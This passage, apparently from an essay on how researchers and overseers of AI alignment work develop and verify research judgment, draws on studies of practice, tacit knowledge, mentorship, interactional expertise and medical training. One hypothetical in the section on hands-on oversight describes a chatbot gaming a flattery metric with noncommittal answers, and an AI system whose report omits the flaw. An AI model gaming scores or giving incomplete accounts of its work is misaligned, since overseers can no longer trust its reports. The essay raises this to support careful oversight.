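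The evidence on professions is also thin. It consists of seven correlations from studies of computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. None of the studies covered scientists, and none met Ericsson and Harwell's criteria. The researchers who studied referees said that most of the hours they had counted weren't relevant to making accurate calls. The results therefore give little reason to think that practice is useless for research judgment, but they don't show how much practice a researcher needs.

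### How long scientists take

A doctorate, the usual preparation for independent research, typically takes about six years in the United States and three or four in Britain. Much of the difference comes from coursework, funding and custom, so neither figure is a good estimate of how long it takes to learn to judge research.

Ages at major discoveries give longer estimates. Ericsson and colleagues cite a study of the 120 most important scientists of the nineteenth century, who published their first work at an average age of 25.2 and their greatest at 35.4. A gap between first and greatest work would exist even if judgment never improved, so this is weak evidence for another ten-year rule. If a scientist published steadily from 25 to 60 and every paper had the same chance of being her best, her best paper would come at 42.5 on average. Age at greatest work also depends on luck, money and finding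 a good problem.

Expertise seems to take longer to acquire than it used to. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, which he calls the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, specializing more narrowly or working in teams. Jones found that over the twentieth century, the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors produced their major work rose by about six years, and the age at which they began producing major ideas rose by about eight.

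In a young field, newcomers have less to learn. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that the share of Nobel-winning physicists who did their prize-winning work by age 30 peaked at about 31% in 1923, while physicists were developing quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he wrote his founding paper on the subject in 1925. Alignment research is also young, so a newcomer might contribute sooner than in an older science. Early discoveries like Heisenberg's show that original work doesn't always require a long apprenticeship. They are much weaker evidence that young researchers can reliably tell good ideas from bad ones, because lists of Nobel laureates leave out the young physicists who were equally confident about ideas that failed.

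The most successful scientists do not always advance fastest early in their careers. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers in science, music, sport and chess. Among German scientists, Nobel laureates took longer to become full professors than winners of the country's highest national science award who never won a Nobel. Laureates also had more experience in other disciplines and outside science. Across the studies of scientists, the two groups' averages for this broader experience differed by 0.58 standard deviations.

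Güllich and colleagues suggest three explanations, including that varied experience improves a person's later ability to learn. Selection may also contribute, because a scientist who started late and still won a Nobel Prize probably had unusual strengths, and most people with slow starts never appear in the comparison. In sport, Güllich and colleagues found that athletes who reached international junior championships were 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach senior ones. Preferring slow starters in general would be a mistake, but a training programme that admits only the fastest may miss some of the people who would eventually do best.

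Years of experience leave large differences in researchers' output unexplained. Hayes describes a 1963 study that compared outstandingly productive chemists and mathematicians with others of the same age, education and experience. The first group published eight times as much. Some gap was inevitable because that group was chosen for its productivity, but people with equally long careers had still achieved very different amounts.

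### How long it takes to verify judgment

Suppose Lena repeatedly chooses the better of two research options, and all she ever learns is whether she was right. Tossing a coin would give her a 50% hit rate. The number of choices needed to distinguish her from the coin is approximately

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1−p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

- n is the number of choices, each independent of the others.
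- p is her true hit rate.
- 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that someone who is only guessing has a 5% chance of appearing to differ from chance.
- 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the test has an 80% chance of detecting Lena's skill if she has it.

If she is right 60% of the time, the top of the fraction is about 1.39 and the bottom is 0.1. Dividing and squaring gives about 194 choices. The number rises steeply as her advantage shrinks, from about 47 choices if she is right 70% of the time to about 780 at 55%.

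If Lena finishes two projects a year, she would need about 97 years to verify a 60% hit rate and about 23 years to verify a 70% rate. If she instead makes five short predictions a week, such as whether a small experiment will show an effect, she would need about 39 weeks for the 60% rate and 9 for the 70% rate. Some accelerated military training takes a similar approach, giving people many short cases with quick feedback.

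A senior researcher's record may therefore contain much less evidence than it seems to. A researcher who has completed ten long programmes would have to be right about at least nine for the record to differ significantly from coin tossing. With a true hit rate of 70%, she would have about a 15% chance of doing that well. Her colleagues might reasonably trust her for other reasons, such as the quality of her arguments, but they couldn't establish her skill from the outcomes alone.

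Researchers can develop good judgment much faster than anyone can verify it, because they learn more from each project than whether it succeeded. When a project fails, Lena can find out that her test questions were too easy, or that the effect she saw in a pilot came from a bug. A colleague can explain which warning sign she missed. She might have good judgment after ten projects, long before anyone could prove it by counting her successes.

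She could also verify her skill faster by predicting quantities. If she forecasts that a chatbot will endorse 30 of 100 false claims, a result of 32 means she was close and a result of 90 means she was far off, although a simple right-or-wrong score might count both as misses. But nine weeks of good short-term predictions would verify only her skill at making them, not her skill at choosing a three-year programme.

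## What do researchers learn by working beside other researchers?

Researchers learn from their colleagues as well as from their own results. A doctoral student spends years in a laboratory, watching how other people choose experiments and decide which results to believe.

### Learning by example

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, and his *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is the classic text on it. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist coordinates many small movements to stay upright, but she may not know how she does it, or may be wrong about how. Polanyi thought science depends on similar skills, because explicit rules never fully determine what a scientist should conclude from her observations.

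If nobody can state the rules, students have to learn by example. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces a passage in which Polanyi describes an apprentice who watches and imitates a master. The apprentice trusts the master's methods before he can explain why they work. He gradually picks up the rules of the craft, including some that the master follows without knowing it.

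Polanyi thought that learning this way requires some uncritical imitation, which means students may copy mistakes too. If Lena's supervisor always ignores the first training run of the day, she can't tell whether he has learned something about the machines or is just superstitious. Hogarth's typhoid physician could have taught his students to feel patients' tongues, even though his doing so spread the disease.

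### The TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed a new device from one laboratory to others to examine how a practical skill spreads. The device was the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Nobody had previously got gas lasers to work above about half an atmosphere, because the electric current tended to form an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem with very short pulses of current. It had a working laser in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970.

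The TEA laser suited Collins's purpose because it was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and people could easily tell whether it worked. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America.

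A lot had been written about the laser by then. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Many had to go back with more questions after their first attempts failed. Four of the 12 connections Collins mapped involved someone working at the other laboratory for a longer period.

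Every laboratory that taught others to build a laser had built a working one itself. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who knew all the details but had never built one. People may need practical experience to pass on a practical skill, even if they can discuss the field fluently without it. Collins later called this kind of fluency interactional expertise.

Secrecy explains some of these results. The university groups were competing, and some researchers admitted they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The early articles served mainly to establish who had been first. If everyone had published all they knew, fewer groups might have needed a visit.

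But the builders themselves didn't know which details mattered, so openness would not have been enough. An experienced scientist from the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer, which people had thought unimportant.

Laboratories also passed on mistakes. One gave others the equations for shaping the laser's electrodes and left them with the impression that the shapes had to be very precise. A group that received this advice found the electrodes impossible to make, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Meanwhile, a British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

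Collins acknowledges that he chose a case where tacit knowledge would be unusually easy to see, because the technique was new and experimental. He also allows that someone could have reinvented the laser without help.

### The quality of sapphire

To detect gravitational waves, physicists needed mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck, because such mirrors add less noise to the signal. They measure this property as a quality factor, or Q, which is higher if the vibration dies away more slowly. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Collins (2001) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody outside Moscow measured a Q above about 50 million in sapphire until 1999, some 20 years after the Russian measurements.

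To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and records how quickly the vibration fades. The crystal can lose energy to the thread, the thread's clamp or the remaining air. These losses make Q look lower than it is, and few errors make it look higher. A low result can therefore mean poor sapphire or poor technique, and the experimenter has to judge how long to keep trying.

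A group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. A Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways to suspend it, but never got a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

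The Glasgow researchers still believed Checkhov. He returned in 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and after about 90 hours of work in a week, they measured a quality factor (Q) of more than 100 million. They got a similar result with American sapphire. One of the Glasgow researchers later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Among other things, the group learned to judge when to trust a result. They had been inclined to accept a Q if several runs in one morning gave the same value. Checkhov would continue for days, making tiny changes, before he believed it. The group's leader told Collins that they had learned patience most of all.

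Watching the Russians at work had also convinced the group within days that the high Q values were real, which gave them a reason to persist. They were right, but a careful experimenter who was honestly mistaken might have seemed just as convincing. Collins notes that a similar series of failures would almost have disproved a claim about the paranormal. The group had better grounds for persisting, because a high Q broke no physical law and most errors would have lowered the measured value.

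Contact with the Moscow group helped the Glasgow group but may not have been essential. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian results with a tungsten wire.

### What the papers left out

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists can gain from personal contact:

- **Concealed knowledge** is what experimenters keep to themselves or journals have no room to print. Checkhov pumped air out of the chamber for only half as long as the Glasgow group did, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. Papers seldom mention such shortcuts.
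- **Mismatched salience** means that two groups pay attention to different details, so one doesn't ask and the other doesn't think to explain. Checkhov used a very short thread, which made it less likely to absorb the crystal's vibration. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues contained a drawing of a short thread, but readers could easily have taken it for a rough sketch.
- **Ostensive knowledge** requires someone to point or demonstrate. The thread needed grease, but too much let the crystal wobble and too little made the thread stick and slip. A Glasgow researcher learned to judge the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal.
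- **Unrecognized knowledge** is something an expert does without realizing that it matters. A visitor may copy the habit without noticing it either.
- **Uncognized knowledge** is the ability to do something without knowing how, such as forming a correct sentence in one's native language. Collins saw none of this pass between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of physics.

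The Russian book had suggested pork fat as the grease, but Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow researchers tried this too and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so their notebook entries included descriptions such as "Fred-greased Russian thread".

Once people know that a short thread works better, they can say so in a sentence. Collins also recommends that papers report how difficult an experiment was, including how many months and attempts the first success took and how many attempts a new sample usually needs. Readers could then judge whether to give up after three weeks of failure.

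Lena could use similar information about the rival method that cut flattery to 4 in 100. If the group had tried twelve versions and published only the best, that version's success was probably partly luck, and she should expect it to do worse on new questions.

### Do great scientists teach judgment?

Apprenticeship might also teach people to choose problems. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman followed the careers of American Nobel laureates in science who won between 1907 and 1972. She interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States, according to the summary of her book *Scientific Elite*. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* reports that many of the laureates had worked under another laureate, usually before either of them won the prize.

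However, most of these laureates had chosen their mentors carefully. Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg note in *Social stratification in science* that, in Zuckerman's account, masters and apprentices select each other. If a famous chemist accepted only the best tenth of applicants and taught them nothing, her students would probably still win more prizes than other chemists' students.

Academic family trees don't solve this problem. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective reports that an analysis in *Nature* connected 702 of 736 laureates in a single network of mentors and students, but ordinary professors might be almost as closely connected.

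In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to control for selection by matching mentors who later won a prize with similar mentors who never did. They used records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017, and matched the mentors on 11 characteristics, including discipline, citations, publications and number of students. The matched mentors had similar records from the start of their careers until the year of the prize, so Ma and colleagues reasoned that both groups should have attracted equally talented students.

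Protégés who graduated before their mentor won a prize were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves as the protégés of the matched mentors, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. Adjusting for other differences, including the protégés' own citations and coauthors, reduced these ratios to 2.1 and 1.4.

The matching seems to have worked fairly well. The two groups of protégés found their first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and their IQ scores did not differ significantly in a sample for which Ma and colleagues had data. For about ten years, the protégés of the mentors without prizes averaged more citations, 37 a year against 28. The future prizewinners' protégés then overtook them.

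But Ma and colleagues matched the mentors but not the students. A student with unusually good judgment might notice that one of two professors with equal records has better ideas, and choose to work with her. The student would then already have the ability that Ma and colleagues attribute to the mentor. On the other hand, adjusting for citations may hide some of the mentors' influence, because good mentors may help their protégés do work that other scientists cite.

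Prizes also reflect reputation, and a celebrated mentor can nominate former students. The ratios were much the same for protégés who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. Those protégés had time to build their own reputations, though their mentor's nomination could still have helped them later.

Protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them. Ma and colleagues suggest that these protégés had learned skills they could apply to new topics, such as selecting problems and framing questions. That would be research judgment, but the study didn't measure it, and prize committees may just prefer people who have established their own topic.

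Later mentors may matter more than earlier ones. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) analysed 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as doctoral students and in postdocs, the temporary research posts that often follow a doctorate. Their postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than their doctoral mentors did. Selection could also explain part of this difference, because postdoctoral mentors can see what applicants achieved as students.

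### Measured skills of doctoral students

The education researcher David Feldon and his colleagues measured students' skills directly. They recruited biology students who began doctorates at 53 American institutions in 2014, and each year collected a research report or proposal that each had written alone. Two experts scored each text without knowing who wrote it, assessing skills such as framing testable hypotheses, designing experiments and basing conclusions on data.

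In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) studied intensive courses that students took just before or after their first year. Of 294 students, 48 had attended either a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a summer programme of four to eight weeks. Across 115 comparisons of skills, publications and integration into academic life, these students did no better than the others. Before correction for multiple comparisons, at most four differences were statistically significant, when about six would be expected by chance, and all four favoured students who had not attended.

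The study could have missed a modest benefit. The smallest difference that it had an 80% chance of detecting was roughly

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/48 + 1/246) = 0.44

where d is the effect size, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A course that raised skills by 0.2 standard deviations would probably have gone unnoticed. The students also attended many different courses and were not randomly assigned to them, so a few good courses could have disappeared in the average.

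Feldon and colleagues suspect that intensive courses leave too little time between lessons. They cite a study in which students who learned statistics over six months understood it better than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. Learners often believe that concentrated teaching works better, which might explain why boot camps get enthusiastic reviews.

Longer training did not guarantee progress either. *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) followed the students for four years. About 35% improved steadily, 13% got worse before improving, and the other 52% stayed level or declined slightly.

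Students also reported who took part in their laboratories' activities. The odds that a student would improve steadily were 4.2 times as high if postdocs joined in laboratory discussions. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of students without such postdocs improved steadily, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.2 gives odds of 1.05, or a 51% chance, which is about two and a half times as high.

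Having postdocs in the laboratory made no significant difference unless they took part in discussions. Advanced doctoral students seemed to help too. When they joined discussions, the odds that a student would progress between the third and fourth years were 4.5 times as high. Neither supervisors' activities in the laboratory nor students' reports of faculty mentoring predicted improvement.

Supervisors may still matter. They recruit the postdocs and influence whether people feel free to speak, and if nearly all of them join discussions, too few are absent for a useful comparison. The estimate for postdocs is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 11.1. Feldon and colleagues tested 78 possible predictors, and the share of missing skill scores rose from 31% in the first year to 57% in the fourth. Laboratories with talkative postdocs might also have been better in other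 ways.

Interviews with 82 students make the result more plausible. About half described postdocs as valued mentors or teachers, most often mentioning hands-on instruction and feedback. A postdoc at the next bench can correct a mistake on the day it happens, while a busy supervisor may not hear about it until the next meeting.

### What requires presence or years

Apprentices watch demonstrations, get corrected and can hear about unpublished failures. A demonstration has to happen in person if it depends on touch or on details that nobody thinks to record, such as the feel of a greased thread. Lena works mostly on a computer, so she could use a video call to watch a colleague inspect a training run. Brian Uzzi, one of Ma's coauthors, believes that mentors pass on tacit knowledge best in person, and Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, reports that he worries about remote work.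 But his study did not compare remote and in-person mentoring.

A student needs someone who sees the work and corrects it before the student has wasted much time. Telephone calls helped some of the laser builders, so that person doesn't always have to be in the room. Medical residency makes such supervision part of a doctor's job, and mentors in alignment research can provide some of it online. Sharing a room still has an advantage, because a colleague may overhear Lena planning her three-week experiment and ask why she hasn't read the ratings first.

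Learning about unpublished failures requires access and trust more than time. If a laboratory kept good records, a newcomer could review ten years of failed experiments in a few days. But researchers may be reluctant to share such records with competitors, or to write down mistakes that make them look careless.

The Glasgow group learned its technique in about three weeks of joint work spread over a year. But its members were already trained physicists, and a beginner would have needed much longer to understand what Checkhov was doing.

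Choosing problems is harder to learn quickly by watching, because the results come so late. A mentor can describe her earlier choices instead, but she now knows how they turned out and may remember her reasons as better than they were. Her old grant proposals would be more reliable, since she wrote them before she had the results. A student could read one, predict what happened, and then ask her.

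## Can someone judge research without having done it?

Harry Collins learned how physicists work by talking to them. Although he couldn't do their calculations, help build their detectors or contribute to their papers, he was joining in their technical conversations by the end of the 1990s. He came to think that someone in his position could make reasonable technical judgments. If he is right, an overseer might learn to judge alignment research by talking with researchers for long enough, without doing experiments.

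### Contributory and interactional expertise

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call the ability to do a field's work "contributory expertise". A physicist who builds detectors or analyses their data has it. "Interactional expertise" is the ability to discuss the field as its members do, without being able to do its work.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a community's language and practice depend on each other, but that one person can learn the language without the practice. Nobody could talk about tennis as players do if there were no players, but someone who has never held a racket can learn to talk that way from them. Collins and Evans claim that, for making technical judgments, this person can understand tennis as well as players do, even though she can't play. They also conjecture that, in principle, no test in words alone could tell her from a player,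 and they present this as a bold guess for others to test.

They don't think people can get this expertise from reading. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves he believed he had detected years earlier. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it, because physicists no longer trusted Weber's claims. Someone who knew the field only from its publications might have taken the paper very seriously, and Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, writes that to outsiders it looks like a possible Nobel Prize winner. Physicists could be wrong to ignore a paper because of its author, but someone who doesn't know that they ignore it can't ask whether they are right.

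### The imitation games

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans use a version of the parlour game that inspired the Turing test. A judge from some community questions a real member and a pretender, then tries to tell from their answers which is which. In one of their experiments, judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colours normally, according to the researchers' own account, quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). Blind people also do much better at pretending to be sighted than sighted people do at pretending to be blind. Collins and Evans explain that blind people have listened to sighted people all their lives, while few sighted people have spent much time among the blind.

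Ribeiro and Lima object that the result depends on the judge. A colour-blind judge knows what other people get wrong about colour-blindness and can ask about it, but a judge with normal vision may not know what to ask. In *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016), Collins and Evans reply that the judge does matter, but that the pretender still has to give plausible answers. How impressive a pass is therefore depends on how hard the questions were.

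*Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported Collins's test on himself, in which he posed as a gravitational-wave physicist. A specialist in the field wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a real physicist in the field both answered them. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and two picked him as the physicist.

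The rules helped him by excluding mathematics, which he couldn't do, and personal questions such as who had supervised his doctorate. The organisers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. These choices are defensible because the test was meant to isolate his technical understanding, but someone overseeing research would have to deal with the mathematics too.

In 2015 Collins took a larger test, partly to find out how much he had forgotten. He answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32 points per person.

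| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Marks from two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 19 |

Collins scored almost as well as the specialists, and far better than scientists who worked down the corridor from them. The highest-scoring of those scientists had learned about the subject from seminars, popular articles and service on review committees. Contributory expertise in a neighbouring science, even with some reviewing experience, evidently did not make up for the lack of long immersion in the specialists' field.

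The marks people gave are more relevant to oversight than the marks they received, because an overseer has to recognise good answers written by others. Collins separated the specialists from the astronomers by 10 points, slightly more than the specialists did. The two social scientists in the last column could hardly separate anyone. So few people took part that the exact gaps mean little, but the pattern supports the claim that Collins had learned both to give answers and to judge them.

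### What passing the test shows

Specialists already knew the answers to all these questions. Collins might have learned what physicists believe without learning how to judge new claims. If Lena knows that a drop of five questions can be due to chance, she can say so in an interview, but she might still miss the problem in a new study that reports its results differently.

Collins came closer to a judgment of that kind in a 2000 argument with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO. LIGO was building detectors 4 kilometres long, and Collins suggested that it needed more research on noise first. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, and that making the instrument a hundred times longer would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power-recycling, a technique the large detectors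 needed to get enough light. It had not. Barish accepted that the new set-up could bring new noise, but expected tedious engineering problems rather than a fundamental obstacle.

Collins had found a real gap in the argument, though he had taken his general case from a disaffected LIGO scientist. He couldn't establish whether the gap mattered. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, after an upgrade, so no unknown source of noise had prevented detection. But that doesn't show how sure Barish should have been in 2000.

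Collins concluded afterwards that interactional expertise is almost never enough for judgments of this sort, mainly because of responsibility. Barish had to act on his view and answer for it, while nothing depended on what Collins thought. That reason would not rule out an overseer, who has to answer for the decision. But Collins also once tried to work out some principles of data analysis himself, and ended up in another heated disagreement with the physicists. Collins and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

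Collins's expertise also went out of date. One question in the 2015 test was why a future detector should be underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air, and he was convinced that the physicists had got it wrong. But he had missed a change of view over the previous ten years, as physicists found that ripples in the ground mattered more.

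Learning through conversation did not save Collins much time, either. He first interviewed gravitational-wave researchers in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and spent more time with them than with any other group, including sociologists. That decade of fairly intense contact is about as long as the usual estimate for becoming an expert by practice. Collins had no physics degree and was writing books on sociology at the same time, so an overseer with technical training could probably learn faster. Sociologists who do fieldwork more commonly spend one or two years with a group, but nobody has shown that this is enough to pass his test.

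Collins took longest to learn whom to believe. When he read the physicists' emails about the 2015 detection, he knew only about 20 of the 45 people writing, and he guesses that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. He could fill a technical gap with a phone call, but he couldn't learn as quickly who tended to exaggerate.

### Do experts make better leaders?

The imitation games test what people can say. The management researcher Amanda Goodall has studied what happens to organisations whose leaders used to be very good at the work.

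*Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (Goodall, 2009) followed 55 British universities and 157 of their heads. Expert panels graded the universities' departments in 1992, 1996 and 2001. Goodall scored each head by how often other researchers had cited their work, adjusted for discipline. The five universities that gained the most top-rated departments between 1992 and 2001 had heads with an average score of 13.6, compared with 3.1 at the five that gained the fewest. Universities whose heads scored 10 points higher in the early 1990s had about four more top-rated departments in 2001, or three after Goodall adjusted for the university's income and the head's age and discipline.

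The heads had earned about 95% of their citations before they took charge, which gives some support to the idea that highly cited heads cause universities to improve. Universities with more top departments in 1992 did not have heads with significantly higher citation scores in 2001, which is some evidence against the alternative that successful universities simply attract famous scholars. However, the heads' scores in 1996 did not significantly predict improvement by 2001. A university that has decided to invest in research may also hire a distinguished scholar as part of the plan, then improve for other reasons. Goodall acknowledges that nobody assigns leaders at random.

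The evidence from hospitals is weaker because it comes from a single year. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) examined the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties. Those run by physicians scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index. Physicians ran 16 of the 21 hospitals on the ranking's overall honour roll, but only about 4% of all American hospitals. Goodall notes that the best hospitals may be more likely to look for physicians to lead them. Among the cancer hospitals, whether the chief executive was a physician explained only 9% of the variation in quality.

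Sport provides better measures of success. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2008) used data from 15,000 professional basketball games and found that coaches who had been outstanding players about 20 years earlier won more. The difference appeared within 12 months of a coach's arrival, which a slow improvement already under way would not easily explain. However, a club that hires a former star as coach might also spend more on players that year.

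*Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (Goodall and Pogrebna, 2014) covered 141 leaders of Formula One teams from 1950 to 2011. Cars from teams led by former drivers finished in the top three in 17% of their entries, compared with 16% under former mechanics, 12% under managers from other industries and 8% under engineers with degrees. Former drivers and mechanics, taken together, still did better than the other two groups after adjusting for the team, season and circuit.

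Goodall and Pogrebna present this as evidence for leaders who have done the core work, which they take to be driving. But few of the mechanics had raced, and their teams did almost as well as the drivers' teams. The mechanics had worked closely with drivers for years, while the engineers knew the theory but were often less directly involved at the track. Collins could reasonably cite the mechanics as evidence for his view.

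These studies also measure much more than judgment. Goodall interviewed 26 university heads, who gave four reasons why scholars might lead better: academics respect them, they understand research, they set a high standard, and their appointment signals to everyone that research matters. Only their understanding of research would clearly help an overseer of AI, since an AI system presumably won't work harder out of respect. A 1967 study of research institutes, which Goodall and Pogrebna cite, comes closer to the overseer's situation. It found that the leader's technical skill predicted researchers' creative performance better than the leader's ability to motivate people did. This is still a correlation, and the best researchers may have chosen to work for the most skilled leaders.

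### Which parts of oversight need hands-on work?

The case for hands-on experience is that finished reports leave out much of what can go wrong. Suppose Lena reads an AI system's report that a new training method has cut a chatbot's flattery to 2 answers in 100. The statistics are sound and the test questions are varied, but the chatbot now answers "it depends" to nearly everything, which the scoring program counts as not agreeing with the user. A researcher who has been misled by a similar result will read the raw answers before she believes the figure. If the AI system didn't notice the problem, it won't be in the report, and Lena will have no reason to be suspicious if she relies on the report alone.

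Practice can also give a researcher a sense of what an experiment can show. Someone who has tried to measure flattery knows how much the result changes when she rewords the questions, and may see at once that a proposed experiment can't detect the effect it was designed to detect.

Outsiders can learn some of this through conversation. Researchers tell each other about failures they never publish, so a fluent outsider may well have heard of the chatbot that gave noncommittal answers. But outsiders can't learn from conversation what nobody has noticed or put into words, as the laser builders found. New methods are the hardest to learn about this way, because researchers haven't yet built up stories about them.

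Science already depends on people who judge work they don't do. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes interactional expertise as the medium of peer review and review committees. No journal editor has done every kind of experiment the journal publishes, and the manager of a large technical project can't do each engineer's job. They can still ask what would change the conclusion, notice a missing comparison, and get a second opinion. An overseer could also order a new experiment, which a journal's reviewer usually can't.

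Most reviewers and editors have done research of some kind, so their example shows only that a person can judge work without having done that particular work, not that a person can judge it without having done any research. Collins and Evans are themselves unsure whether project managers rely on interactional expertise or on practical experience from another field. *On interactional expertise* (Selinger and Mix, 2004) objects to treating activists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equivalent, and these groups do differ greatly in how much research they have done. Journals rely on editors, but that doesn't show that editors judge accurately.

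The reply is most convincing for setting the direction of research. To decide whether flattery matters more than another fault, Lena has to know what researchers have tried, who would be harmed and which arguments specialists find weak, and she can learn this by talking to people. Hands-on researchers get little useful feedback on such choices, so they may not have much of an advantage. The same goes for checking whether a report's conclusions follow from its evidence.

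Hands-on experience matters more when the overseer has to decide whether to rely on a result whose flaws the report may not mention, or whether an unfamiliar experiment can work at all. A fluent overseer could still set priorities herself and send a sample of results to colleagues who have run similar experiments, as long as she knows enough to pick the right colleagues and to recognise when she needs them.

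## What does medicine show about experience and supervised practice?

Doctors, like researchers, learn by working for years beside more experienced colleagues. But hospitals record deaths, infections and complications, so researchers can compare a doctor's experience with what happened to her patients.

### How residency works

A residency is the paid, supervised work in which a new doctor learns a specialty after medical school. In the United States it lasts three years for general internal medicine, five for general surgery and seven for neurosurgery. Residents may work up to 80 hours a week. At 60 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, a general surgery resident works 14,400 hours over five years.

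A surgical trainee becomes independent in steps. At first she assists while a senior surgeon operates. Later she operates with the senior surgeon beside her, then with the senior surgeon elsewhere in the hospital but ready to come. She goes through these steps separately for each kind of operation, so she may be removing appendixes with little supervision while still only assisting with liver surgery.

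The American Board of Surgery requires general surgeons to perform at least 850 operations before certification, which is about three a week over five years of training. A doctoral student might finish four or five research projects in that time.

Supervisors regularly rate residents' progress. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* compared primary care residents' ratings for professionalism and communication with patients' reviews of the same doctors a year later. Doctors with higher ratings got better reviews. The link between ratings and patients' health is less clear. An earlier study of general surgeons found no association between their overall ratings and complications among their patients.

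Doctors believe they learn from cases. A senior doctor interviewed for *Professional approaches in clinical judgements among senior and junior doctors* recognised a severely underactive thyroid from a man's voice before seeing him, although nobody else had thought the voice significant. Junior doctors also compared patients with earlier ones, but did not yet fully trust those comparisons. However, doctors tend to describe successes in interviews, and are less likely to remember an odd voice that turned out to mean nothing.

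### Do doctors keep improving after residency?

*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice. The more experienced doctors did worse on at least some measures in 45 of the evaluations and better in only two.

Younger or more recently trained doctors did better in all 12 evaluations of knowledge. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which treatments help people survive a heart attack, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited. In another study, of 39,007 heart attack patients, mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and how many patients the doctor saw.

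Most of the 62 evaluations measured knowledge or whether doctors followed current standards. A doctor who hasn't heard of a new drug will score badly on these even if her judgment is excellent. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that older doctors may be better at diagnosis or at complex cases, a possibility nobody had rigorously tested. Still, up-to-date knowledge probably affects care. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 American internists in which patients of the doctors with the highest knowledge scores were less likely to receive tests and treatments of little value.

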